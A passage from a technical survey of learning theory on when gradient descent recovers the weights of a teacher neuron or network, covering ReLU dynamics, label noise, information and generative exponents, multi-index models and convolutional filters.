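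A random start in high dimension is nearly perpendicular to v. The cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√d. A lemma in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) puts the angle between 60 and 120 degrees with high probability. If t = 90 degrees, |v| = 1 and |w| = 0.1, the turning speed is (π/2) / (2π · 0.1) = 2.5 radians, or 143 degrees, per unit of time. This speed drops as the student grows, because |w| is in the denominator.

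The length follows

d|w|/ds = −|w|/2 + |v| (sin t + (π − t) cos t) / (2π)

which at this start is −0.05 + 0.159 = 0.109. The bracket is positive for every angle below 180 degrees and grows as the angle falls. A student that starts at 90 degrees therefore never gets shorter than 0.1, or than 0.318|v| if it starts longer than that. At t = 0 the bracket equals π, and the length settles at |v|.

Combining the two equations gives an exact law: |w| sin t / (π − t) shrinks by the factor e^(−s/2), whatever the start. Since |w| cannot go to zero, the angle must, and w converges to v. For the example, the equations give:

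| Time s | Angle | Length of w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 0.10 |
| 1 | 17° | 0.37 |
| 2 | 6.6° | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.08° | 0.99 |

The dimension does not appear in these equations. Starts close to −v take longer but can still succeed. A student of length 1 that starts one degree away from −v first shrinks to less than 1% of its original length, turns around after about 10 units of time, and then grows toward v.

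### The trouble at the origin

That detour passes close to w = 0, the only point where the gradient of the loss is undefined. For a unit vector v, the gradient tends to −v/2 if w approaches the origin along v, to 0 if w approaches from the opposite side, and to something in between from other directions. Standard proofs for gradient descent choose the step size using a bound on how fast the gradient can change, and no such bound exists near the origin. A student that starts exactly opposite to v shrinks toward the origin forever.

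Much of the work on single neurons is about keeping the student away from the origin. Tian (2017), in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, considered students that start closer to v than the origin is, so that |w − v| < |v|. From such a start, gradient flow on the population loss keeps reducing the distance to v, so the student can never reach the origin. In high dimension, sampling from a large ball around the origin would almost never hit this region. Near the origin, however, the region's boundary is almost flat, so nearly half of all tiny starts lie inside it. Tian drew w uniformly from a ball of radius ε√(2π/(d + 1))·|v| around the origin and proved convergence with probability at least (1 − ε)/2, without a rate. The other half of the starts succeed too, as the angle equation shows.

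*Learning ReLUs via Gradient Descent* (Soltanolkotabi, 2017) starts gradient descent at the origin. The ReLU has no slope at zero, so software has to assign one. If the assigned slope is positive, the gradient at w = 0 is a negative multiple of the average of ReLU(v·x) x, which equals v/2 for Gaussian inputs, so the first step is in the direction of v. If the assigned slope is zero, the gradient is zero and w stays at 0.

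This theorem covers a finite sample of n Gaussian inputs with noiseless labels. The error is at most |v| at the start, and the bound halves with every step, so 20 steps bring it below a millionth of |v|. The start is fixed, so only the sample is random, and the probability of success is at least 1 − 9e^(−γn) for a constant γ. The sample has to be larger than a constant times d, but a much smaller one is enough if v has known structure such as sparsity. In that case each step projects the weights back onto a set that depends on v. For instance, the set can be all vectors whose entries have absolute values summing to no more than those of v, which requires knowing that sum in advance.

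### From Gaussian inputs to general ones

Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *Learning a Single Neuron with Gradient Methods*, asked how much of this depends on Gaussian inputs and on the ReLU. Their central tool is an identity for the gradient of any single neuron with activation σ:

∇F(w)·(w − v) = E[ (σ(w·x) − σ(v·x)) · σ′(w·x) · (w·x − v·x) ]

If σ never decreases, the first and last factors never have opposite signs, so the product is never negative and gradient flow never moves the student away from v. To show that the student gets strictly closer to v, Yehudai and Shamir count only inputs near the origin on which both neurons fire. They assume the inputs are spread out enough that, in the plane of w and v, their density stays above some β > 0 within some radius α of the origin. They also assume that σ rises at a minimum rate on an interval just above zero.

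If the inputs are bounded and the start satisfies Tian's condition |w − v| < |v|, gradient flow and gradient descent then converge exponentially fast, and stochastic gradient descent reaches any chosen accuracy with high probability. A tiny random Gaussian start meets the condition with probability close to 1/2. For d = 100 and a standard deviation of 0.001 per coordinate, their formula gives at least 47%. With Gaussian densities, the rate formula guarantees only that the squared distance to v falls at least as fast as e^(−0.0016s), while near v it actually falls like e^(−s).

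For a ReLU neuron and any rotationally symmetric input distribution, the angle between the learned and true weight vectors provably never grows, as in the Gaussian calculation. This raises gradient flow's probability of success to 1 − e^(−cd), for some constant c > 0, when the initial weights are drawn from a Gaussian of variance 1/d.

The angle argument does not hold without the symmetry. Yehudai and Shamir ran gradient descent in two dimensions with v = (1, 0) and Gaussian inputs centred at (0, 1) instead of the origin. Starting from (−1, 1), (−1, 0.5) and (−1, 0), the student reached v each time, but its angle to v first increased. They left proving a high-probability guarantee for such inputs as an open problem.

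### Inputs and activations that defeat gradient descent

Some restriction on the inputs is necessary. Suppose each input is one of the d coordinate vectors, chosen uniformly, and the teacher has weight 1/√d on every coordinate. Only the i-th coordinate vector affects the student's i-th weight. If that weight starts negative, the ReLU is off on that input, so the weight's gradient is zero and it never changes. With a symmetric random start, this happens to about half the weights. Yehudai and Shamir proved that, with probability exponentially close to 1, at least a quarter of all the weights are stuck, so the loss stays at least a quarter of that of a student that always outputs zero. If the random start favours one sign, they flip the signs of the coordinate vectors so that the argument still holds.

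The difficulty comes from the flat half of the ReLU. If the slope of the activation is at least some γ > 0 everywhere, gradient descent converges exponentially from every start, provided only that the inputs have bounded second moments and vary in all directions. Other algorithms can also handle the coordinate example above. GLMtron, from 2011, leaves the factor σ′(w·x) out of its update. A weight that is stuck under gradient descent then increases, because the label is 1/√d while the weight's output is 0.

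Even with Gaussian inputs, the activation must be restricted too. Yehudai and Shamir show this with periodic activations, using an earlier theorem that the gradient at any fixed w is then almost the same for every v. Exponentially small noise therefore makes the training path independent of the teacher for exponentially many steps. This requires fast oscillation. For unit vectors and the activation cos(ωz), the average product of the teacher's and student's outputs is e^(−ω²) cosh(ω² cos t), which is exponentially small in d at a random start only if ω is of order √d. By contrast, the ReLU has information exponent 1, as Li and colleagues note, meaning that its output correlates linearly with the hidden direction.

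### Adding a bias

Neurons in practice compute ReLU(w·x + b), with a trainable bias b. One can treat b as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1, but then the inputs have no spread in that direction, so the theorems above no longer apply. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) showed that adding a bias changes the learning problem itself.

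For bounded inputs with a density bounded below, the only points with zero gradient, apart from the origin, are the teacher and the students whose bias is so negative that they never fire. These students fill a region of weight space where the loss is constant at F(0), the loss of always outputting zero, so gradient descent that starts there stays there. For Gaussian inputs, the gradient at very negative biases is tiny but not zero. For example, a student with |w| = 1 and b = −5 fires on about one input in 3.5 million.

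How often a random start fails depends on how one draws the bias:

- If every weight and the bias are uniform on [−1, 1] and the inputs fill a ball of radius r around the origin, gradient descent never moves with probability above 1/2 − r√d. At d = 100 and r = 0.01, that is at least 40% of starts. The bias is negative half the time, and such small inputs rarely outweigh it.
- If the bias starts at zero, as is common, a teacher with a very negative bias still causes trouble. Vardi and colleagues take a teacher that fires only on a thin cap at the edge of the ball. With probability close to 1/2 the cap lies where the student is off, so the gradient contains no information about v, and the student ends at a loss of F(0).

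The second failure often leaves only a small loss. When the inputs are uniform on the ball, the loss is exponentially small in d, so the student predicts almost perfectly even though it has learned nothing about the teacher's weights. Vardi and colleagues also construct inputs that fall into the cap half the time, and for these the remaining loss can be arbitrarily large if the ball is large enough.

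Their positive result uses the loss itself to keep the student away from both the flat region and the origin. If the loss at the start is below F(0), gradient descent with small enough steps never lets it rise back to that level, and the student converges to v exponentially fast. For Gaussian inputs without a bias, the loss formula turns the condition into

|w| < (2/π) |v| (sin t + (π − t) cos t)

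With |v| = 1 and |w| = 0.1, the condition holds for every angle between w and v up to about 134 degrees. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one random start in a trillion has a larger angle. If the neuron has a bias, a start with a small random w and zero bias meets the condition with probability 1 − e^(−cd), as long as the teacher's bias is not too negative. For Gaussian inputs this exception matters little, because for any ε, training ends either at the teacher or at a loss below ε.

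This argument does not require symmetry, so it also settles the problem Yehudai and Shamir had left open. However, the exponential rate comes with very large constants. For inputs of length about √d, the theorem's bound on the number of steps grows like d²², but the exact solution for Gaussian inputs takes about ten units of time in any dimension.

| Proof | Inputs | Start | Probability of success | Rate |
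|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tian | Gaussian, population loss | Tiny ball around 0 | At least (1 − ε)/2 | None given |
| Soltanolkotabi | n Gaussian samples | Exactly 0 | At least 1 − 9e^(−γn), over the sample | Error bound halves each step |
| Yehudai and Shamir | Spread out, bounded | Tiny Gaussian | Close to 1/2 | Exponential |
| Yehudai and Shamir | Spread out, rotationally symmetric | Gaussian, variance 1/d | 1 − e^(−cd) | Exponential, for gradient flow |
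| Vardi and colleagues | Spread out, bounded, bias allowed | Small sphere, zero bias | 1 − e^(−cd) | Exponential, with tiny constants |

All five results guarantee recovery of the weights for a single student neuron. Xu and Du proved that with two or more student neurons fitting the same teacher neuron, the loss falls only at a rate of 1/T³ in the number of steps T.

### When no neuron fits the labels

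Mean-zero label noise that is independent of the inputs does not change the population gradient, so gradient flow on the population loss still finds v. Agnostic learning of a ReLU is the counterpart of learning a halfspace with adversarial noise. In this setting, v is the weight vector of the best-fitting ReLU, and opt is that ReLU's loss, defined here as half the mean squared error.

For a ReLU without a bias, the gradient still brings the student near v when opt is small. With both vectors held at length 1, only their directions matter. The clean part of the gradient turns the student toward v with strength (π − t) sin t / (2π). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the arbitrary part of the labels can push sideways with strength at most √opt. At 90 degrees the clean pull is 1/4, so it is stronger than the sideways push whenever opt is below 1/16. The angle then shrinks until the two can balance,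 at roughly 2√opt radians. If opt is 0.0025, which is 1% of the loss of always outputting zero, the student gets within about 6 degrees of v. The angle is of order √opt, rather than opt as for halfspaces, because the squared loss grows with the square of the angle.

Algorithms therefore aim for a loss of O(opt) + ε. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2026) summarises the reasons. Without assumptions on the inputs, efficient algorithms cannot achieve any constant multiple of opt. With Gaussian inputs, they still cannot achieve opt + ε. Part of the evidence for the Gaussian case comes from the lower bounds for statistical-query algorithms in *Near-Optimal SQ Lower Bounds for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLUs* (2020).

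A bias makes the agnostic problem harder as well. If the best ReLU is active on at least half of the inputs, earlier algorithms reach error O(opt) + ε with about d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The first efficient algorithms for an arbitrary bias appeared in *Agnostic Learning of Arbitrary ReLU Activation under Gaussian Marginals* (2024) and a 2025 paper.

The starting point is again the cause. For a known activation and a target of unit length, Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that simple gradient descent on the unit sphere reaches a loss of order α²·opt. For a ReLU, α is the probability that the target fires divided by the probability that the target and the starting student both fire. Without a bias, α is about 2 when the student starts nearly at a right angle to the target, so a random start is good enough. If the target is instead ReLU(v·x − 3), it fires on 0.135% of inputs.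 Near a right angle, both neurons fire on only 0.135% of that 0.135%, so α is about 740 and α² about 550,000, which makes the guarantee too weak to be useful. A start within about 39 degrees of v brings α down to a constant.

Zarifis, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained such a start in *Robustly Learning Monotone Generalized Linear Models via Data Augmentation* by turning the problem into one about halfspaces. They replace each label with 1 if it exceeds a chosen threshold and 0 otherwise. The new labels follow a noisy halfspace with nearly the same direction, and a constant-factor solution of the kind described in the last section is close enough to start from.

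The algorithm then adds noise to the inputs but keeps the labels, replacing x by ρx + √(1 − ρ²) z, where z is fresh Gaussian noise. This blurs the edge of the student's active region, which strengthens the signal while the student is still poorly aligned with v. The ideal ρ is the cosine of the angle between the student and v. This angle is unknown, so the algorithm reduces the noise gradually during training. For every known activation that never decreases and has slope at most b, the method reaches error C·opt + ε with about d(bW)²/ε + d/ε² examples, where W bounds the length of the target vector and C is the same constant for all such activations. Earlier guarantees got worse for larger W or for certain activations.

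A loss of O(opt) + ε does not guarantee that the student has found the direction of v. If the best ReLU fires so rarely that always outputting zero achieves this loss, a student can meet the bound without having learned anything about v.

The 2026 paper concerns the number of labels a learner needs. Even with noiseless labels, a learner that receives random examples needs about d/p of them if the target is nonzero on a fraction p of inputs, because it takes about d nonzero labels to determine d weights. A learner that can choose its own inputs needs about 1/p queries to find one input with a nonzero label, and then finds the others by querying nearby points. For d = 1,000 and p = 0.135%, this means fewer than 2,000 queries instead of about 740,000 examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Diakonikolas and colleagues nearly match this query count with arbitrary labels and a loss of O(opt) +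 ε, and prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Their result requires a learner that can query any point. A learner that can only pick which inputs to label from a random pool still needs about d/p labels, unless the pool is larger than any polynomial in d.

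## How much a random start reveals about the hidden directions

A single ReLU neuron is easy to learn partly because its gradient pulls the student toward the teacher's vector v with constant strength, even when the student starts at a right angle to v. For many other activations, the strength of this pull depends on how much the student already overlaps with v, and a random start in high dimension has very little overlap.

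Let w and v be unit vectors in d dimensions with overlap m = w·v. If w is uniformly random, the size of m is typically about 1/√d, because m is distributed like any one of w's d coordinates, whose squares sum to 1. At d = 10,000, this is 0.01, which corresponds to an angle of 89.4 degrees. The chance that a random start has an overlap beyond ±0.1 is about 10⁻²³, so restarting until one does is impractical.

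*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) splits training into a search phase and a descent phase. The search phase ends with weak recovery, when the overlap reaches a level that does not shrink as d grows. The overlap then climbs to 1 in the descent phase. The length of the search phase depends on the activation's expansion in Hermite polynomials.

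### Hermite polynomials and the information exponent

The first four Hermite polynomials are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1, He₃(z) = z³ − 3z and He₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3. If z is standard normal, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. Any activation σ with a finite mean square is a sum of the terms cⱼ Heⱼ(z)/j!, where cⱼ is the average of σ(z) Heⱼ(z). For Gaussian inputs,

E[Heⱼ(w·x) Heⱼ(v·x)] = j! mʲ

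and the average is zero if the two degrees differ. A student σ(w·x) therefore has the following population loss against a teacher σ(v·x):

F = Σⱼ (cⱼ²/j!) (1 − mʲ)

The information exponent k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which cⱼ is not zero. The ReLU, which equals z/2 + |z|/2, has exponent 1, while z² and |z| have exponent 2. The function z³ has exponent 1 because z³·z has a positive average, but subtracting 3z raises the exponent to 3.

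### How long the search takes

Gradient flow on the unit sphere changes the overlap at the rate (1 − m²) Σⱼ cⱼ² mʲ⁻¹/(j − 1)!. As long as m is small, the lowest term dominates:

dm/ds ≈ C mᵏ⁻¹, with C = cₖ²/(k − 1)!

For k = 1 the overlap grows at a steady rate, and the search takes a time that does not depend on d. For k = 2 the growth is exponential, and the search takes about log d/(2C). For k ≥ 3 the quantity 1/mᵏ⁻² falls at the constant rate (k − 2)C, so the search takes about

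d^((k−2)/2) / ((k − 2) C)

At k = 4 and d = 10,000, 1/m² has to fall from 10,000 to about 1. Raising the overlap m from 0.01 to 0.02 takes three quarters of the run, and 99% of the run has passed when m reaches 0.1. The loss stays flat for nearly the whole run and then drops suddenly.

One-pass stochastic gradient descent relates search time to the number of examples. Each step uses a new example and moves the weights by δ/d times its gradient, so M steps take time δM/d. Over those steps, the random part of the gradients moves the overlap by about (δ/d)√M, which must stay below the initial overlap of 1/√d or it obscures the signal. So δ can be at most about √(d/M), and the time at most √(M/d). A search that takes time S therefore needs about dS² examples, which is dᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3.

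Ben Arous and colleagues proved that this count is essentially right. The overlap stays near zero throughout the run if the number of examples is far below d for k = 1, d log d for k = 2 or dᵏ⁻¹ for k ≥ 3. For k ≥ 3, this assumes that the step size stays within the limit above. With a suitable step size, the overlap converges to 1 with probability tending to 1 if the number of examples is far above d for k = 1, d(log d)² for k = 2 or dᵏ⁻¹(log d)² for k ≥ 3.

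The theorem covers starts with m ≥ 0. This is no restriction for an even activation, because v and −v give the same function. For odd k ≥ 3, a student with negative overlap drifts toward m = 0, where the pull toward the true direction vanishes, so the guarantee applies to only half of random starts.

At d = 10,000 and ignoring constants, the search takes about 92,000 examples for k = 2 and 10¹² for k = 4. The descent phase then needs only about d more examples for any k. In experiments with d = 3,000, runs that started at an overlap of 0.5 converged quickly for both z² and z³ − 3z, with 1.5 million examples available. From random starts, the runs with z³ − 3z used almost all of their 90 million examples on the search.

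If the student's activation differs from the teacher's, training may achieve only weak recovery. Ben Arous and colleagues give an example where the loss is −m² + m⁴ plus a constant. The overlap grows as it does for k = 2 but settles at 1/√2, which leaves the student 45 degrees from v. A linear student with a teacher z² − 1 gets no signal from the population loss, which is the same for every w on the sphere.

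### Smoothing the loss

One way to shorten the search is to change the loss. Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, replace the loss at w by its average over the points (w + λz)/|w + λz|, where z is a random unit vector perpendicular to w. For k = 4, the leading part of the loss that depends on v is proportional to −m⁴. Moving w by λz changes m to m + λ z·v before the rescaling, and z·v is a random number of size 1/√d. The average of the fourth power is

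m⁴ + 6m²λ²/d + 3λ⁴/d²

The middle term is quadratic in m, so near m = 0 it gives a much steeper slope than m⁴. The averaging also cancels much of the noise in each example's gradient. At d = 10,000, m = 0.01 and λ = 10, smoothing makes the signal about 300 times stronger relative to the noise.

With λ = d^(1/4), one-pass stochastic gradient descent on the smoothed loss needs about d^(k/2) examples for k ≥ 3, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k = 4 and d = 10,000, this is 10⁸ instead of 10¹². The proof assumes that the student knows the teacher's activation and starts with a positive overlap of order 1/√d or more. In the paper's experiments with k = 3, 4 and 5, in 256 to 8,192 dimensions, the number of examples needed grew roughly like d^(k/2). No efficient method that uses the labels only through averages of y·h(x), for functions h of the input, can do substantially better.

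### Using the same examples twice

Reusing examples gets past this limit because the labels then no longer enter linearly. Lee, Oko and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit*, illustrate this with a student neuron σ(w·x) that starts at w = 0, keeping only the part of the gradient that involves the label. The first step on an example (x, y) with step size η gives w = ησ′(0) y x. A second step on the same example adds

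η y σ′( ησ′(0) |x|² y ) x

If η is about 1/|x|², the label has now passed through the nonlinear function σ′, so gradient descent correlates the inputs with a transformed label, which can have a lower information exponent than the original. For example, if y = He₃(v·x), the average of y·(v·x) is zero but the average of y³·(v·x) is 324, so cubing the labels lowers the exponent from 3 to 1.

Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, proved that two large steps on the same batch of order d examples can be enough for weak recovery. In their simulations, a single ReLU student in 5,000 dimensions reached a clear overlap with a He₃ teacher after two steps on the same 15,000 examples, but learned nothing when each step used a fresh batch. Neither method worked for He₄ in a fixed number of steps. He₄ is even, so its labels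 are the same for x and −x, and no transformation of them can correlate linearly with the input's component along the hidden direction v. Squaring the labels lowers the information exponent from 4 to 2, but the number of steps needed then grows with log d.

Lee and colleagues ran gradient descent long enough to handle such cases. They proved that a two-layer network trained with reused batches learns any polynomial of v·x when the number of examples is d times a power of log d. The neurons align closely with v, which is stronger than weak recovery, and the error on fresh inputs tends to zero. For the proof, they trained the two layers one after the other and chose the activations to suit the argument, but they also tested a standard network of 1,024 ReLU neurons on a He₃ teacher. It reached low test error with roughly d examples when it reused them, while one-pass training had not achieved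 weak recovery even with more than d² examples.

Once the labels can be transformed, the number of examples an efficient algorithm needs depends on the generative exponent. *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models* (Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, 2024) defines this as the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. It is 2 for even polynomials and 1 for all other polynomials. If the generative exponent is k*, an efficient algorithm succeeds with about d^(k*/2) examples, or d if that is larger, and there is strong evidence that no efficient algorithm needs fewer. With unlimited computing time, about d examples are always enough.

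Transforming the label does not help with every function. For y = z² e^(−z²), both exponents equal 4. Almost every label y comes from two values of z², one below 1 and one above. Given the label, z² − 1 averages to exactly zero over these two values, so no transformation of the label can reveal a quadratic signal.

The table gives the number of examples for d = 10,000, ignoring constants and all logarithmic factors except the one in d log d.

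| Teacher's activation | Information exponent | One pass | One pass, smoothed loss | Generative exponent | Best efficient algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 10⁴ | no gain | 1 | 10⁴ |
| z² | 2 | 9 × 10⁴ | no gain | 2 | 10⁴ |
| He₃ | 3 | 10⁸ | 10⁶ | 1 | 10⁴ |
| He₄ | 4 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 2 | 10⁴ |
| z² e^(−z²) | 4 | 10¹² | 10⁸ | 4 | 10⁸ |

These counts assume moderate label noise. *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* shows that under heavy noise, efficient algorithms can need many more samples than a search with unlimited computation, even in apparently easy cases.

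### Several hidden directions

In a single-index model, the label depends on the input only through one inner product v·x. In a multi-index model, it depends on several, as it does for any teacher with more than one neuron. Let z₁, z₂, … be the inner products of the input with perpendicular hidden directions. Finding one direction can make the next easier to find. In the target z₁ + z₁z₂, the term z₁z₂ has exponent 2 by itself, but once the student has aligned with the first direction, this term acts as a linear signal for z₂.

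In *SGD learning on neural networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) turn this into a number called the leap. When the target's Hermite terms are put in some order, each term adds its total degree in directions that no earlier term contains. The leap L is the largest such addition, minimized over all orders. The target z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ has leap 1, but its last term alone has leap 4. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that one-pass training takes about dᴸ⁻¹ steps, or d if L = 1, and prove it for a class of targets with Gaussian inputs and a modified training procedure.

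They also trained a network with 300 neurons on inputs of 100 random signs. The target had four terms of degree 1, 5, 9 and 14, each containing all the variables of the one before, so the leaps are 1, 4, 4 and 5. The network learned the terms in order, after roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps, with a plateau before each.

The generative exponent extends to several hidden directions in the same way. *Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* describes the standard procedure, which finds some of the directions, conditions on them, and then searches for the rest.

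### Finding the subspace without finding the neurons

The leap measures how hard it is to find the space that the teacher's vectors span, which is less than finding the vectors themselves. Take a teacher that sums r ReLU neurons with perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uᵣ. Its degree-1 part is half of (u₁ + … + uᵣ)·x, which reveals only the sum of the vectors. This is why, as Li and colleagues show, two ReLU neurons have leap 2 although one has exponent 1. The degree-2 part is proportional to

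(u₁·x)² + … + (uᵣ·x)² − r

The squares of x's components along the r hidden directions add up to the squared length of x's projection onto their span. This sum is the same for any r perpendicular unit vectors in the span, so the degree-2 part reveals the subspace but no individual neuron. The ReLU has no degree-3 part, so the first term that can distinguish the neurons is of degree 4. According to *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning* (2026), Ren and Lee (2025) found a similar order in training, where second-order information can reveal the subspace before higher-order terms separate the directions.

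Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) base their proof in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit* on the second-order signal, for targets that are polynomials of a fixed number of hidden directions. While the weights are tiny, each gradient step on n examples multiplies every neuron's weight vector by nearly the same matrix, up to sign. This matrix is the average of ℓᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, where ℓᵢ depends only on the i-th label and the loss function. With unlimited data, it has nonzero eigenvalues only in the hidden subspace, with sizes from 1 down to some 1/κ. A finite sample adds noise of size √(d/n) in the other directions.

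After T steps, the component along the weakest hidden direction is about κ⁻ᵀ/√d and the noise is about (d/n)^(T/2). The component exceeds the noise if n is larger than about κ² d^(1+1/T), so a single step needs on the order of d² examples and more steps need fewer. With too many steps, however, every neuron turns toward the strongest direction and the others are lost. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore stop after about √(log d/log κ) steps, which reduces the number of examples needed to d times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of d.

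That applies to very large d. At d = 10,000 and κ = 2, the full condition on n, without its constants, gives about 4 × 10⁸ examples for one step, 10⁷ for two and 5 × 10⁷ for three.

The algorithm then draws new biases and trains only the output weights on fresh examples. With probability tending to 1, the error on new inputs tends to zero. This recovers the function and finds the hidden subspace, but does not match any neuron to a teacher neuron. The matrix also has to reveal all the directions at once, which excludes targets where one direction becomes visible only after another. Whether the matrix contains a signal can depend on the loss. For He₄(z₁) + He₄(z₂), the squared loss gives a matrix with no signal, while the Huber loss, which grows only linearly for large errors, transforms the labels enough to produce a signal.

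For several directions, the theorem of Dandi and colleagues also guarantees only overlap with the subspace they span. *Awakening of the Buddha* (2026) shows that, for one class of teachers, gradient descent on the population loss of a ReLU network learns the entire teacher subspace while the loss stays near its initial value. But the individual neurons point in mixtures of the teacher's directions.

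### When each teacher neuron appears

Individual neurons emerge in the setting of Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*. The teacher is a sum of P neurons a₁σ(v₁·x) + … + a_Pσ(v_P·x) with perpendicular unit vectors and nonnegative output weights, and σ is even with information exponent k > 2. The student trains both layers at once with one-pass stochastic gradient descent from a tiny random start. Each teacher neuron has a student neuron that eventually converges to it, in direction and in size. If that student starts with overlap m₀, and the teacher neuron has output weight a, the match happens after about

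T = 1 / ( (k − 2) C a η m₀ᵏ⁻² )

steps of size η. This is the search time for a single neuron from earlier in this section, now divided by aη. The transition is abrupt: slightly before T the student neuron is still tiny and has almost no overlap with its teacher neuron, and slightly after T it has nearly converged. A teacher neuron with half the output weight takes twice as long for the same initial overlap. If the output weights fall off as a power of the neuron's rank, the many sudden drops in the loss add up to a smooth power-law curve.

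When k > 2, each student neuron aligns with a single teacher neuron. Suppose a student starts with overlaps of 0.02 and 0.01 with two equally weighted teacher neurons. For k = 4, 1/m², where m is the overlap, falls at the same rate for both, starting from 2,500 and 10,000. By the time the first overlap is large, the second has only reached about 0.0115, so the student ends up aligned with the first neuron. For k = 2, the overlaps stay in a 2 to 1 ratio as they grow, so the student ends up pointing between the two teacher neurons.

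With probability 1 − δ, a student of about P log(P/δ) neurons recovers all P teacher neurons, if P is at most a small power of d. The number of examples is dᵏ⁻¹ times a polynomial in P and the inverse of the smallest output weight. The student neurons that match no teacher neuron stay negligible. The theorem does not cover the ReLU, which is not even. The ReLU's degree-1 and degree-2 parts also move the student neurons toward mixtures of the teacher's directions before its degree-4 part can separate those directions.

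## Training both layers: the same procedure can succeed or fail

Most of the guarantees so far keep the output weights fixed and train only the weight vectors. When gradient descent trains both layers, an output weight with the wrong sign can turn a neuron away from the teacher. The clearest case is a small convolutional network, which applies one weight vector w, called a filter, to k separate blocks of the input, called patches:

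f(x) = a₁ ReLU(w·x₁) + … + aₖ ReLU(w·xₖ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th patch, with p coordinates.

### One filter with fixed output weights

Brutzkus and Globerson fixed every output weight at 1/k. They proved that this network is hard to learn for arbitrary inputs by encoding a puzzle in the training data. The puzzle is to divide a set of elements into k groups so that no group contains all of any subset on a given list. The filter has one block of weights per group, and an element belongs to a group if that group's block gives it a clearly positive weight. For each element, one training input has the label 1/k, which forces some block to give the element a positive weight. For each listed subset, one input has the label 0, which prevents any block from giving positive weights to all the subset's members. A filter that fits the data therefore solves the puzzle.

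Gaussian inputs make the problem easy. The patches are independent, so a student neuron on one patch and a teacher neuron on another affect the loss only through the lengths of the filters. Only the k pairs on the same patch turn the student's filter, and each pair turns it as in training a single ReLU neuron. So the angle to the true filter w* shrinks from every start that is not exactly opposite w*. The gradient is also zero at a reversed filter, −0.86w* for k = 20, but this is a saddle point that only exactly opposite starts can reach. For any δ > 0, if ε and the step size are small enough, gradient descent from a random start on the unit sphere reaches a loss of order ε within about 1/ε² steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The filter is then within about √ε of w*.

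### How the output weights steer the filter

Du and colleagues trained the output weights a = (a₁, …, aₖ) as well. Since the output weights can absorb the filter's length, they write w = v/|v| and train v, which leaves only the direction of the filter to learn. Let w* have length 1, let t be the angle between v and w*, and let S and S* be the sums of the student's and the teacher's output weights. The population loss is

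L = (1/4π) [ (π − 1)(|a|² + |a*|²) − 2(g(t) − 1) a·a* + (S − S*)² ]

where g(t) = (π − t) cos t + sin t is the angle factor of the Gaussian ReLU kernel. It falls from π at 0 degrees to 1 at 90 degrees and 0 at 180 degrees.

Gradient descent moves v along the part of w* that is perpendicular to v, with strength

(a·a*) (π − t) / (2π|v|)

Because the factor π − t is never negative, each step turns the filter toward the true one if a·a* is positive and away from it if a·a* is negative.

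The filter in turn affects the output weights. Under gradient flow, a·a* changes at the rate

(1/2π) [ (g(t) − 1)|a*|² + S*(S* − S) − (π − 1) a·a* ]

When the angle is below 90 degrees, the first term is positive and pushes a·a* up, which turns the filter further toward w*. Above 90 degrees, the term is negative and has the opposite effect. The second term favours the true filter until S passes S*. It is strongest at the beginning because S approaches its target quickly, about ten times as fast as the other components of a when k = 20.

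### Three conditions and two phases

Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent with small enough steps recovers both w* and a* if the start meets three conditions:

- the angle between v and w* is below 90 degrees;
- a·a* is positive;
- |S| is at most |S*|.

Each step preserves all three conditions. The angle shrinks because a·a* is positive. The product a·a* stays positive because the first two terms of its rate of change are nonnegative and the third only shrinks it toward zero. S never passes S* because its target, S*(k + g(t) − 1)/(k + π − 1), is no larger than S* in absolute value.

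Convergence has a slow phase and a fast one. With step size η, each step multiplies sin² t by at most

1 − η cos t · (π − t) a·a* / (2π|v|²)

At a random start, cos t is about 1/√p and a·a* is of order |S*||a*|/k, so the angle hardly changes at first. This slow phase lasts about 1/(ηβ cos t₀) steps, where t₀ is the initial angle and β is the smaller of the initial a·a* and (g(t₀) − 1)|a*|². Once the angle is well below 90 degrees and a·a* is comparable to |a*|², the loss falls geometrically, so the number of further steps grows like log(1/ε). In a run with k = 20 and p = 25, the loss dropped for about 10 steps while S approached S*, then decreased slowly for about 200, and then fell quickly.

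### Four sign choices

Du and colleagues draw the starting v uniformly from the unit sphere and the starting a uniformly from a ball of radius |S*|/√k. This radius guarantees the third condition, because |S| is at most √k|a|. Reversing v changes the angle from t to 180 degrees minus t, and reversing a changes the sign of a·a*. So one of the four starts (v, a), (v, −a), (−v, a) and (−v, −a) meets the other two conditions, and gradient descent from that start recovers the teacher's weights.

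A single random start thus succeeds with probability at least 1/4. Four runs, one for each sign choice, always include a success, and the run with the lowest loss is the successful one. Independent restarts with success probability 1/4 would take 17 runs to reach a 99% chance of at least one success. With high probability, the initial signal is large enough that the successful run takes a number of steps polynomial in k and p.

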